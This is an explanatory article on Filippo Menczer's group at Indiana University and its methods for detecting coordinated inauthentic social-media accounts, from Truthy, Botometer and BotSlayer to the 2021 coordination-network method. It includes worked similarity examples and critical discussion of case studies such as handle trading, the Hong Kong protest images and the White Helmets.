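# Filippo Menczer's work on detecting coordinated networks of inauthentic accounts

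## Before 2021: from scoring single accounts to monitoring coordinated bots

Filippo Menczer is a computer scientist at Indiana University Bloomington who studies how social media is manipulated. With colleagues and students, he has developed methods for finding groups of accounts that secretly act together, often to make an opinion or a false story look more popular than it is. Their main method, from 2021, links accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. In the decade before that, the group studied how suspicious messages spread on Twitter, scored single accounts for signs of automation, and in 2019 released BotSlayer, a tool for spotting content that accounts likely to be bots were promoting together.

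Menczer has a degree in physics from the Sapienza University of Rome and a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from the University of California, San Diego, according to the *Bio Sketch* on the website of Indiana University's Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research (CNetS). He directs the university's Observatory on Social Media, which investigates how misleading information spreads online and builds free tools to help others investigate it. Students have led several of the papers and written much of the software.

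### Where the term comes from

Facebook coined the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, trace the idea to a white paper that the company's security team published in 2017, after the uproar over false news in the 2016 US election. The paper used the term "false amplifiers" for inauthentic accounts that coordinate to manipulate political discussion, and the newer phrase replaced it a year later. Facebook has removed pages and accounts under that heading since at least July 2018. In a video explaining the phrase, Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, described groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

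Facebook's main targets were influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public opinion through social media. Its staff called them information operations. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, reported that Facebook had taken down more than 50 networks in a year. He explained that it judged them by behaviour and ignored content because most of what such campaigns post is not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if it really came from the people it seems to come from. Menczer's group works on the same premise.

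Facebook has since narrowed its definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of its parent company, Meta, limits the term to especially sophisticated deception, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or appear authentic. The legal scholar evelyn douek had already objected that the term sounds more exact than it is. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), she argued that coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree, and that drawing the line involves a value judgement.

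Rogers and Righetti ran into this difficulty. They found nineteen highly coordinated networks on Facebook, and an influence operation among them shared links in nearly the same pattern as a media group circulating its own news stories. They could not tell the two apart until they looked at who was behind the accounts. An outsider can measure the traces coordination leaves, but identifying inauthenticity usually takes further investigation. Below, the term refers to accounts that work together while misleading others about their identities or their connection to each other.

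### Truthy: following the message

The Indiana group first studied messages and later turned to accounts. In *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media*, Ratkiewicz, Conover, Menczer and colleagues (2011) tried to detect political astroturf, meaning campaigns that look like spontaneous grassroots activity but are run by one person or organisation. Their model case came from a Massachusetts special election, in which nine fake accounts posted 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared a candidate. Enough of the targeted users shared the link to push it to the top of Google's results for the candidate's name.

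Their system, Truthy, took its name from Stephen Colbert's word for things people believe on feeling. It tracked memes, which the researchers defined as hashtags, links, mentions of users or the full text of tweets. For each meme, it drew a network of accounts, with an arrow from A to B whenever B retweeted A or A mentioned B. A classifier then used 31 features of the meme, most of which described the shape of this network. Astroturf tended to produce odd shapes, and the most telling sign was a pair of accounts that repeatedly retweeted or mentioned each other.

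The researchers reported 96% accuracy, but they measured it on data they had resampled to balance astroturf and legitimate memes. Human reviewers had labelled 366 memes, only 61 of them as astroturf. The resampled set contained 171 astroturf memes, so many must have been copies, which make a test easier if the classifier has trained on the same item. Without resampling, the result was weaker but still useful for a first attempt. Accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 83% for a rule that calls every meme legitimate, and the classifier caught 45 of the 61 astroturf memes.

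Some of the campaigns it uncovered were coordinated across accounts. One account, @PeaceKaren_25, posted over 10,000 tweets in four months, nearly all supporting Republican candidates, and a second account retweeted every one of them. About ten bots smeared Chris Coons, the Democratic Senate candidate in Delaware, and varied their hashtags and links to avoid detection. Ratkiewicz and colleagues warned that methods based only on the properties of accounts could miss such abuse, because genuine users who have been deceived help spread it. Their own system had to catch campaigns early, they wrote, because once a campaign catches on with the public, its spreading pattern looks just like that of an organic one.

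### Botometer: scoring one account at a time

The group's best-known tool, however, assessed accounts one at a time. In May 2014 the lab released BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, to recognise social bots on Twitter. A social bot is an account that software controls at least in part. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) explain in *BotOrNot* that the service computed more than a thousand features of an account and produced a bot score, an estimate of how closely the account resembled known bots. By 2016 the service had answered over a million requests through its website and its API, the interface through which programs read from or post to an online service.

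Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Botometer helped identify more than 10,000 automated accounts that were discouraging people from voting, according to *You can join the effort to expose Twitter bots* (Hui and Torres-Lugo, 2019), an article by two doctoral students in the lab. A detector of single accounts could expose this coordinated campaign because the participants were recognizable as bots.

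Other campaigns give such a detector much less evidence. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) gives an example involving Twitter handles, the names that begin with an @ sign. It is unremarkable for one account to change its handle, but several accounts that take turns using the same handles are almost certainly working together. No feature of any single account would reveal this. Training a classifier on labelled examples of bots and humans also doesn't teach it to flag a person who posts on instructions.

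The best early evidence for this second point came from South Korea, where the secret service had used Twitter accounts to help Park Geun-hye win the 2012 presidential election. Court proceedings later made a list of participating accounts public, so researchers could study accounts known to belong to one operation, which they can rarely do. Keller, Schoch and colleagues, in *How to Manipulate Social Media* (2017), grouped the accounts by their activity and their text. In a later article, *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, they compared the agents' accounts with those of regular users and found that traces of coordination separated the two better than the individual characteristics that bot detectors rely on. This was one campaign by one agency, but the same team later studied eight campaigns, and Stier, Keller and colleagues, in *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, stressed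 that humans ran the "troll farms" behind them.

Other researchers had argued for studying accounts together before Menczer's group did. Pacheco and colleagues credit Cresci and colleagues (2017) and Grimme and colleagues (2018) with exploring the weakness of single-account methods against coordinated bots. Grimme and colleagues asked in their title whether detecting social bots is sufficient. Pacheco and colleagues also list group detectors that others had already built. SynchroTrap (2014) and Debot (2016) looked only for accounts that acted at the same times, and Giglietto and colleagues (2020) looked only for accounts that shared the same links on Facebook.

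### BotSlayer: watching a topic in real time

BotSlayer was the Indiana group's first attempt to give the public a tool for detecting coordination. Menczer (2019) announced it in *BotSlayer* on 13 September of that year. Two practical problems motivated it. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *BotSlayer* that most studies of manipulation came out months or years after the events. Hui and Torres-Lugo had also noticed that journalists, campaigners and small businesses often knew better than the lab which discussions were likely to attract manipulators, but lacked the means to collect and analyse the data.

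A user installed BotSlayer on a rented cloud server or another machine, then entered a Twitter developer key and a set of keywords on the topic of interest. Twitter's filter API returned a continuous stream of matching tweets. BotSlayer extracted hashtags, account handles, links, images and videos from each tweet, which its developers called entities. The 2020 version also extracted phrases. BotSlayer stored the entities in a database and gave each one a suspicion score called the "BS level" (short for BotSlayer).

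The score is based on four features, which the software computed over sliding four-hour windows. Suppose a hashtag appears in 100 tweets in one window and in 600 tweets by 240 accounts in the next.

| Feature | How BotSlayer computed it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tweets containing the entity in the window | 600 |
| Trendiness | Volume divided by the volume of the previous window | 600 / 100 = 6 |
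| Diversity | Number of different accounts divided by the number of tweets | 240 / 600 = 0.4 |
| Botness | Level of bot-like activity, based on the accounts' bot scores | for instance 0.7 |

Volume and trendiness have to be considered together, because a hashtag that goes from one tweet to six also has a trendiness of 6 but is too small to be a concern.

Diversity differs from the other measures because Hui and colleagues considered middling values the most suspicious. They offered this as an intuition, and simple arithmetic supports it. If 600 accounts had each tweeted the hashtag once, diversity would be 1, as might happen when many people react to the news. If three accounts had posted all 600 tweets, it would be 0.005, and the likely explanation would be a few spammers or enthusiasts. A value of 0.4 means that each account posted two and a half times on average. Enough accounts are taking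 part to make the topic look popular, but they repeat themselves, as accounts run to promote it might.

A logistic regression combined the four features into one number. In its standard form, this method multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results as *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₄*x*₄, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The developers fitted the weights to examples that people had labelled by hand. A plain weight can only make the score rise or fall steadily as diversity grows, so favouring middle values requires transforming that feature first, but their 2019 paper does not describe such a transformation.

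The dashboard showed the 1,000 most suspicious entities in an automatically refreshed table. Users could sort it by other measures, go back to earlier points in time, or search for the same entity on Google, Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and 4chan. A button opened Hoaxy, another of the Observatory's tools, which drew an entity's diffusion network. Each dot was an account, coloured by its bot score, and each line was a retweet, quote or mention that had spread the entity. The ranking was automatic, but a person still had to decide whether the pattern amounted to a campaign.

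The weakest part of the free, open-source edition was its measure of botness. Its simple rules raised an account's score for fast growth in the number of accounts it followed, a high ratio of accounts followed to followers, frequent tweeting, or a default profile picture. On accounts with known labels, Hui and colleagues reported an AUC of about 0.70, which means that the rules ranked a random bot above a random human about 70% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Averaging over hundreds of accounts smooths out some of these errors, but not systematic ones. For example, a rush of genuine newcomers with default pictures would still look bot-like as a group. Users could plug in a better detector, and a second edition, which was free but proprietary, included one.

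### What users found with it

Hui, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported in *BotSlayer*, a demonstration paper, that almost 300 users had installed the tool, including journalists, academics and civil society organisations. The lab's main example of its use dates from before the launch. On 10 July 2019, a BotSlayer system that the lab had following US politics flagged a burst of tweets from mostly brand-new accounts with names ending in strings of digits. All the tweets promoted one YouTube video, a false news report attacking Bill Browder, a financier at the centre of a dispute between the United States and Russia. Hui and Torres-Lugo wrote that closer inspection revealed more than 80 likely bots. The 2020 paper calls them a Russian botnet but doesn't present evidence of who ran it.

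According to the same paper, one user reported that BotSlayer had identified a large number of coordinated accounts spreading ISIS propaganda right after the death of the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Twitter suspended most of the accounts almost immediately. The suspensions suggest that the accounts broke Twitter's rules, but the paper does not document the events beyond the user's report. The examples show that BotSlayer could find coordination, but neither of the two BotSlayer papers measures how often the entities at the top of the table belonged to real campaigns, or how many campaigns the tool missed.

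BotSlayer was an intermediate step between scoring single accounts and detecting coordinated groups. It examined many accounts at once, but only through the content they had in common, and it rated that content as suspicious largely because the accounts posting it resembled bots. Content from a troll farm staffed by humans would have had a low botness score. Accounts that coordinated in other ways, such as trading handles, would not have appeared in the table unless they also boosted the same content. In 2020, Hui and colleagues named detecting coordination among non-automated accounts as a goal for future versions.

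### The end of BotSlayer

The tool is no longer in service. The Observatory on Social Media's *Archived Projects* lists it as "Currently Unavailable", and the *BotSlayer* entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an independent directory, marks it as "put to rest".

Twitter's decision to end free API access is the most likely cause. BotSlayer needed a stream of tweets, which its users obtained with free developer keys. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk took over the company, Stokel-Walker (2023), in *Twitter’s API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots*, reported that Twitter was about to end free access and that Musk had spoken of charging at least $100 a month. The publication Indicator explained that the free tier that followed allowed programs to post tweets but not to retrieve them. That alone would have disabled BotSlayer for anyone unwilling to pay. BotAmp, which is also archived,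 analysed tweets too. However, the Observatory gives no reason, so this is an inference, and a shortage of money or developers may have played a part.

It is also doubtful that BotSlayer ever included the network method of 2021. Pacheco and colleagues wrote that they planned to build it in. The strongest hint that they did is in the release notes for *BotSlayer v1.3* (Menczer, 2020), dated 17 September, which list a new function for "reporting coordination for each entity". But their paper cites a newspaper story of 15 September 2020, so they were still describing the integration as a plan at about the time version 1.3 came out. The new function was probably something simpler, and no later announcement of the full method in BotSlayer is known. Pacheco and colleagues released their code separately, so other researchers could use the method without BotSlayer.

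## The 2021 method: turning shared behaviour into a network of accounts

Pacheco and colleagues assume that authentic users act somewhat independently. Two strangers may well retweet the same joke, but probably not the same forty obscure posts. The researchers therefore treat a "surprising lack of independence" between accounts as evidence of coordination. The method works the same way whether software or people run the accounts.

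Attackers have practical reasons for leaving such evidence behind. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), who built the SynchroTrap detector and ran it at Facebook, point out in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* that an attacker often runs many accounts from a few machines and has to meet a customer's deadline, such as delivering a set number of likes within a few days. Spreading the activity out to look more natural raises the attacker's costs and lowers revenue. Each action may still look ordinary. Weber and Neumann (2021), in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, describe their target as behaviour that is "typical in nature" but "anomalous in degree".

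### From traces to groups

The method has four phases. It begins with a guess about how the accounts might be cooperating, which determines what behavioural traces to collect. These traces are recorded features of an account's content (words, hashtags, images, links), activity (times and places of posting) or identity (names, handles, profile pictures). For example, an analyst who suspects a group of promoting a disinformation website would collect the links that each account shared. Analysts can also combine traces. Accounts that used the same hashtags at the same times are less likely to match by accident than accounts that only used the same hashtags.

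At this point a support filter drops accounts with too little activity to judge. If two accounts have each posted only the same single image, they match perfectly, but the match is weak evidence of coordination.

The second phase builds a bipartite network, in which each link joins an account to a trace it left. The analyst can process the traces first, for example by grouping locations into countries, or by reducing images to colour profiles so that slightly altered copies count as the same image. The analyst can also weight the links, because sharing an image ten times is a stronger signal than sharing it once, and mentioning a celebrity whom everyone mentions is a very weak one.

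In the third phase, the method projects this network onto the accounts to produce the coordination network. It removes the traces and directly links accounts that had traces in common, weighting each link by a similarity score. Truthy's networks had shown who retweeted or mentioned whom, but accounts linked in a coordination network may never have interacted. This matters because, as Weber and Neumann note, accounts that cooperate covertly avoid direct connections.

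Many of the links are weak and could easily be coincidences, so an edge filter keeps only the strongest, for instance the top 1%. Some traces, such as a handle that several accounts have used in turn, are suspicious enough on their own that no filter is needed.

The last phase extracts groups of accounts, for which Pacheco and colleagues mention several algorithms but use the simplest, connected components. A connected component is a set of accounts that can all be reached from one another by following links. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same group, even if A and C have nothing in common. A single mistaken link can therefore merge two unrelated groups, which is why the researchers use connected components only when they consider all the remaining links suspicious.

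None of these phases requires labelled training data, because the method only compares the accounts in a dataset with each other. This suits outsiders, who rarely have reliable examples of influence operations. Without such examples, however, the method can identify the accounts that are most alike but can't determine which of them mean harm.

### Measuring similarity

The analyst also chooses how to measure similarity. The simplest measure is co-occurrence, the number of traces that two accounts share. If *T*(A) is the set of traces left by account A, then

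co-occurrence(A, B) = |*T*(A) ∩ *T*(B)|

where ∩ selects the traces found in both sets and the vertical bars count them. Very active accounts will share many traces simply because they do so much. The Jaccard coefficient corrects for this by dividing the overlap by the number of different traces that the two accounts left between them:

J(A, B) = |*T*(A) ∩ *T*(B)| / |*T*(A) ∪ *T*(B)|

This gives a number between 0 and 1, but it still treats a viral post and an obscure one alike. TF-IDF, a weighting that comes from text search, counts a trace for less the more accounts share it. In its standard form, the weight of trace *t* for account A is

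*w*(A, *t*) = tf(A, *t*) × ln(*N* / df(*t*))

where tf(A, *t*) is the number of times A left the trace, *N* is the number of accounts, and df(*t*) is the number of accounts that left the trace at least once. Cosine similarity then compares the two accounts' lists of weights:

cos(A, B) = Σ *w*(A, *t*) *w*(B, *t*) / (√Σ *w*(A, *t*)² × √Σ *w*(B, *t*)²)

Each sum runs over all traces. The result is 1 if the two accounts' weights are in the same proportions, and 0 if the accounts share no trace with a nonzero weight.

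Suppose four accounts, A, B, C and D, all retweet the tweet t1. A and B also retweet t2 and t3, C also retweets t4, and D also retweets t5. A real support filter would exclude all four accounts for having so few retweets, but this example omits the filter to keep the numbers small.

| Tweet | Retweeted by | IDF weight |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A, B, C, D | ln(4/4) = 0 |
| t2 | A, B | ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69 |
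| t3 | A, B | ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69 |
| t4 | C | ln(4/1) ≈ 1.39 |
| t5 | D | ln(4/1) ≈ 1.39 |

Without the weighting, every retweet counts as 1. A retweeted three tweets and C retweeted two, with only t1 in common, so their cosine similarity is 1 / (√3 × √2) ≈ 0.41. With the weighting, t1 counts as 0 because every account retweeted it, so the similarity between A and C falls to 0, while the similarity between A and B is still 1.

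| Pair | Co-occurrence | Jaccard | Cosine, unweighted | Cosine with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0 |
| C–D | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only A and B end up in a group. The unweighted scores also show why a support filter is needed. C and D share only t1, as do A and C, but C and D get a higher similarity score because they have done less overall.

Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 125 studies in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* and found that most network methods simply count shared actions, and that cosine similarity, often with TF-IDF weights, is also common.

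### Earlier detectors as special cases

The scheme is general enough to describe several older detectors, each of which amounts to a particular choice of traces, similarity measure and filter.

| Detector | Traces | Similarity | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynchroTrap | Actions with the same target or IP address, close together in time | Jaccard coefficient | Minimum similarity |
| Debot | Times of activity | Correlation that allows for short delays | High correlation |
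| Giglietto and colleagues | The same link shared at almost the same time | Co-occurrence | Minimum number of repetitions |

SynchroTrap fits the general method most closely. Cao and colleagues counted two actions as a match if they involved the same object, such as a page or an IP address, and occurred within a set time of each other, such as an hour. They used the matches to calculate the Jaccard coefficient for each pair of accounts, removed pairs below a threshold and took the connected components. In one month the system caught more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram, and over 99% of the accounts that Facebook's security team sampled were malicious. This is strong evidence that the general approach can work, although Facebook could see the accounts' IP addresses, which outside researchers cannot.

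Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2016), in *DeBot*, reasoned that people cannot stay closely synchronised for long, so accounts that do are most likely bots. Pacheco and colleagues also compare timing but do not conclude that synchronised accounts are bots. Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues, in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media* (2020), first found accounts that had shared the same link almost simultaneously, then connected only those that had done so repeatedly. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues summarise this method in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2021).

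The 2021 method includes these detectors as special cases, but that does not mean it outperforms them. Pacheco and colleagues say that methods looking for different kinds of coordination are not directly comparable, and they present the common scheme as a contribution. Much of the work behind SynchroTrap and Debot also went into making the comparisons fast enough for a large platform, a problem that anyone applying the general scheme has to solve separately.

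### Precision before recall

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are truly coordinated, and recall is the share of coordinated accounts that are flagged. Stricter filters usually raise precision and lower recall. Pacheco and colleagues chose strict filters because ordinary collective behaviour can resemble coordination, as when many unconnected readers post identical messages using a news website's share button.

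Precision is also easier to check than recall. An analyst can inspect the flagged accounts and count the mistakes, but measuring recall requires a list of every coordinated account in the data, which outsiders almost never have. The results are therefore better for showing that a group exists than for estimating how much coordination there is.

Even when the filters are strict, Pacheco and colleagues recommend that someone inspect the suspicious groups and their posts to confirm that the accounts are coordinated and to look for evidence that they are malicious or automated.

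### Coordination without deception

The method's main limitation is that it finds coordination but cannot distinguish deceptive coordination from honest coordination, or bots from people. Weber and Neumann give an example from the aftermath of the 2020 US presidential election, when dozens of accounts posted nearly the same story about leaving a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving away. The accounts were not automated, and either an operation meant to undermine trust in the election or people sharing a joke could explain the similar posts.

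Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether the shape of coordination networks could be used to answer such questions. They took ten campaigns that Twitter had linked to influence operations and compared them with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and randomly chosen users. For each group, they built networks from shared retweets, hashtags, links and similar traces, then trained a classifier on statistics such as the number of linked accounts. On new activity from campaigns it had been trained on, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 out of a possible 1.

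On campaigns and communities not in its training data, its best F1 score was 0.71, with three legitimate samples for every campaign sample. It detected 88% of the campaign activity, but about four in ten of the samples it flagged were legitimate. At a more realistic ratio of nine to one, that rose to about seven in ten in the same weekly analysis. Some of the errors had obvious causes. Members of Congress looked like a disinformation campaign when they reacted to the 2019 State of the Union address, as did British MPs on Remembrance Sunday.

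Vargas and colleagues did not test the 2021 method, which examines the strongest links between accounts instead of summary statistics for a whole community. But their classifier struggled even with labelled examples to learn from, so an unsupervised method is unlikely to be able to separate honest from deceptive groups by similarity alone.

Nizzoli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the 2019 UK general election. The most coordinated communities were small groups of activists and political antagonists, including campaigners against a tax measure called the loan charge. Coordination was almost unrelated to the accounts' bot scores.

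Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish intent or authenticity, and they note that members of social movements coordinate their hashtags to raise awareness of a cause. They propose combining the method with manual inspection and with tools that assess single accounts. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest judgement to people, who according to Weber and Neumann find inauthentic behaviour hard to recognise by eye. Establishing authenticity also does not settle whether a group is harmful. Mannocci and colleagues observe that some Arab Spring protesters hid their identities to avoid government reprisals, while some hate groups coordinate openly.

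### Degrees of coordination

Nizzoli and colleagues also object to the edge filter. They argue that coordination is a matter of degree and that a fixed cut-off turns it into a yes-or-no question without a good theoretical reason. They used TF-IDF and cosine similarity to compare 10,782 of the most active retweeters in the UK election debate. They kept links of any strength that stood out statistically, then raised the threshold step by step and looked for communities at each level.

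As the threshold rose, most of the loan charge campaigners remained linked even when only about the strongest 10% of links were left. Another cluster, which attacked Labour over antisemitism, stayed connected only until about the strongest 45% were left. Any single threshold would therefore suit some groups better than others.

Nizzoli and colleagues showed how much a fixed threshold can hide by removing every link with a similarity below 0.9, which left only six links. This exaggerates the problem for the 2021 method, which has no fixed minimum score and instead keeps a percentage of the links, the strongest 0.5% in its study of retweets. Nizzoli and colleagues' statistical filter left 276,775 links, so the unfiltered network must have had at least that many, and the strongest 0.5% would have been more than 1,300 links.

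Pacheco and colleagues do not address this objection directly, but they say analysts can adjust the filters to accept more false positives in return for fewer missed accounts. The better approach depends on the purpose. Someone studying how political communities organise would lose a great deal by discarding all but the strongest links, but anyone deciding which accounts to report to a platform needs a cut-off, and the weaker links in the UK data largely connect ordinary supporters of the same party.

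However, a percentage filter has a more basic weakness. It ranks links by strength without testing whether they are stronger than chance would produce, so the top 1% will survive and form groups even if nobody in the dataset is coordinating.

Pacheco and colleagues suggested null models as a remedy to explore in future work. A null model is a randomised version of the data that shows how much similarity chance alone would produce. They proposed shuffling the links between accounts and traces many times and projecting each shuffled network onto the accounts. The p-value of a link between two accounts would then be the share of shuffles in which they are at least as similar as in the real data.

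In the example with four accounts, there are 34 possible arrangements in which each account keeps its number of retweets and each tweet keeps its number of retweeters. A and B match exactly in two of them, so they would get a perfect score by chance about 6% of the time. Their match would narrowly fail the conventional 5% test, even though no two accounts could be more similar. A match on many obscure tweets would be far less likely by chance.

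Such tests have not become standard. Mannocci and colleagues, whose survey covers work published up to 2026, list many studies that still use fixed thresholds, and they conclude that the field lacks well-defined null models for judging coordination.

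## What the method found in five sets of Twitter data

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data, using a different kind of trace in each. Their findings range from a fundraising swindle to a gun-control campaign that its organisers had announced in a press release.

| Data | Trace | Support filter | Links kept | Accounts examined | Accounts in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
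| Botometer queries, 2017–19 | Handles | At least 10 records | All | 1,545,892 | 7,879 |
| Hong Kong protests, 2019 | Images | At least 5 tweets with images | Top 1% | 2,945 | 315 in three groups |
| US midterms, 2018 | Order of hashtags in a day | At least 5 tweets and 5 hashtags a day | All | Unclear | 1,809 |
| White Helmets, 2018–19 | Retweeted posts | At least 10 retweets | Top 0.5% | 11,669 | Not reported |
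| Cryptocurrencies, 2017–19 | Posting times | At least 8 tweets | Top 0.5% | 887,239 | Not reported |

### Accounts that traded handles

A Twitter account has a permanent ID number, but its owner can change its handle, and someone else can then take the old one. Links in earlier posts point to the handle, so if a person tweets "I love @kittie" and the account's owner gives up that handle, the link leads to whoever takes it next. A group can take over handles this way to inherit other people's mentions and search results. The researchers conjectured that independent accounts would not share identities.

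Menczer and his colleagues tested the method on a log of 54 million Botometer queries, each of which recorded an account's ID, handle and bot score at the time. They linked two accounts if both had used the same handle. This produced a network of 7,879 accounts, about 0.5% of those examined. The largest group contained 722 accounts that shared 181 handles.

The best evidence of abuse comes from two smaller groups, which other people had also noticed. The handle @GullyMN49 had made the news in June 2015 for an offensive tweet about President Obama. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the handle within five days. Pacheco and colleagues suspect that someone was trying to keep the persona active after users had reported it. Twitter eventually banned the handle, but 21 of the 23 accounts were still active when the researchers wrote their paper. The other group consisted of six accounts that traded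 seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. These accounts posed as political fundraising campaigns to try to take money from both sides, and Twitter has since suspended all six.

The total of 7,879 is less reliable than these examples. Some groups were star-shaped, with one central account that had shared handles with many others. Typically a handle moved from an outer account to the central one and later moved back, which Pacheco and colleagues interpret as hijacking followed by a ransom payment. Such two-way switches were 12 times as common in the stars as elsewhere. If the interpretation is right, many of the outer accounts were victims, but the total includes them. Two strangers could also be linked because one took a handle that the other had abandoned. The researchers applied no edge filter here, so the procedure removes neither kind of mistake.

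### Images from the Hong Kong protests

For the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the researchers conjectured that independent users rarely upload many of the same pictures. They used BotSlayer to collect tweets matching a couple of dozen hashtags in six languages. They excluded retweets, which copy images automatically, and kept 31,772 tweets containing images.

Twitter gives every uploaded image a new web address, so comparing addresses would not reveal copies. Pacheco and colleagues compared colours. They divided the red, green and blue scales into 128 intervals each and recorded how an image's pixels were distributed over them, which gave 384 numbers per image. They treated images with the same numbers as the same trace. They then used the Jaccard coefficient to compare accounts and kept the strongest 1% of links.

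Three groups totalling 315 accounts stood out. One shared pro-protest images with English text, and two shared anti-protest images with Chinese text. One pro-protest image appeared at 59 addresses, with slight differences in brightness and cropping, and one anti-protest image appeared at 61. Brightening or cropping a picture normally changes its colour distribution, so the matching was probably looser than the paper's description suggests.

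The table in the final paper dates these tweets to August and September 2018, before the protests began. This is almost certainly a mistake. In the January 2020 version, Pacheco and colleagues gave the dates as 31 August to 30 September 2019, which also fits BotSlayer's release date.

Nothing in the results shows deception. Protesters and their opponents both have good reason to share the same posters and photographs, and the flagged accounts were about 11% of those examined, which is a lot for a covert operation. The percentage filter would also have kept some groups in any case. Pacheco and colleagues write that the groups shared the same images "significantly more often" than other accounts, but they report no statistical test.

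### Hashtags in the same order

Accounts that post identical text are easy for a platform to catch, so an operator might have a language model reword each message. Pacheco and colleagues, who had GPT-2 in mind, reasoned that the reworded messages would still carry the same hashtags, because the operator needs them to reach the intended audience. They therefore listed the hashtags each account used in a day, in order, and linked accounts whose sequences were identical. A version that also matched nearly identical sequences gave similar results.

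The tweets came from a website that tracked bot activity around the 2018 US midterm elections. Its developers, Yang, Hui and Menczer, started with a few popular political hashtags, repeatedly added others that appeared alongside them, and collected matching tweets from 22 October to 30 December (*Bot Electioneering Volume*, 2019).

It is unclear how many accounts this involved. The 2021 paper's table lists 59,389,305 accounts, which is hardly believable because it would equal nine-tenths of the 66 million monthly users that Twitter (2019) reported having in the United States, on average, in late 2018. The figure probably counts tweets. Documenting the Now (2019), which catalogues collections of tweets, lists one of 171 million tweets about the same elections, gathered over almost a year, so 59 million tweets in ten weeks is plausible.

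In this data the method found 617 daily instances of coordination, involving 1,809 accounts. On 22 October alone it found 32 groups. The smallest were pairs. One pair advertised an online casino, and another shared a list of candidates endorsed by the Humane Society Legislative Fund. The largest group had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence.

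Those 404 accounts were certainly coordinated, but they were probably not inauthentic. When the campaign began in February 2018, Stop Handgun Violence (2018), one of the two groups behind it, publicly invited Twitter users to volunteer their accounts for automatic tweets. Volunteers could choose a tweet for every death or a daily or weekly summary. The advertising agency Rethink took credit for the work in Applied Arts' *Backfire* (2018), a magazine listing that also names the client. The accounts seem to have belonged to real people who supported the cause, much like people who send their representative a form letter.

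In an online summary of their paper, Pacheco and colleagues call this kind of posting "astroturfing" and write that users lend their accounts to such apps "knowingly or unknowingly". Someone who saw only one of the tweets might well have thought that the account's owner wrote it. The researchers also found that some of the claims about shootings did not match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, the campaign's stated source. But inaccurate claims do not make an account fake, and the paper offers no evidence that these users did not know what they had joined.

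The 404 accounts belonged to a larger Backfire Trump network of 1,175. If the total of 1,809 includes all 1,175, a single openly advertised app accounts for about 65% of the coordinated accounts that the method found around the midterms.

### Retweets about the White Helmets

The White Helmets, officially Syria Civil Defence, are volunteers who rescued people from bombed areas during the Syrian civil war and filmed what they saw. A disinformation campaign, which reports traced to Russian sources, accused them of terrorism and organ trafficking. Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that had retweeted unusually similar sets of posts. They used TF-IDF weights and kept the strongest 0.5% of links among 11,669 accounts.

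The resulting network contained groups that retweeted attacks on the White Helmets and groups that retweeted support for them. The paper highlights one of each but does not report how many accounts the method flagged. As in Hong Kong, the network included both sides, which makes it hard to treat as one influence operation. Committed supporters of a cause also often follow the same sources and share the same posts.

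*Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer, 2020) describes in more detail how accounts in this debate worked together, using the same collection of over a million tweets by about 42,000 accounts. The researchers first linked one account to another if it had retweeted the other at least twice, each time within ten seconds of the original post. Most of the accounts promoted in this way had many followers, and several were well-known news outlets, such as RT Arabic and Reuters. The researchers did not conclude that the outlets controlled their fast retweeters, because some of these accounts promoted unrelated outlets indiscriminately and were more likely bots trying to gain followers from popular news.

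Copied text was more revealing. The researchers compared original tweets posted within ten seconds of each other. They scored each pair with a standard similarity measure, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both texts. Most pairs scored low, and higher scores were generally rarer, but scores above 0.7 became more frequent again. This suggested that a separate process was producing near-copies, so they set their threshold at 0.7.

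The most elaborate groups were what the researchers called "news website factories". Dozens of accounts posted the same headline at the same moment, each with a link that seemed to lead to a different news outlet. The sites had the same content and style and differed only in their address and the name in the banner. Any one of these posts would look ordinary. Other groups used automation services to post links to genuine newspapers, and a few very active accounts always posted similar tweets. Botometer could recognise these very active accounts without comparing them with others.

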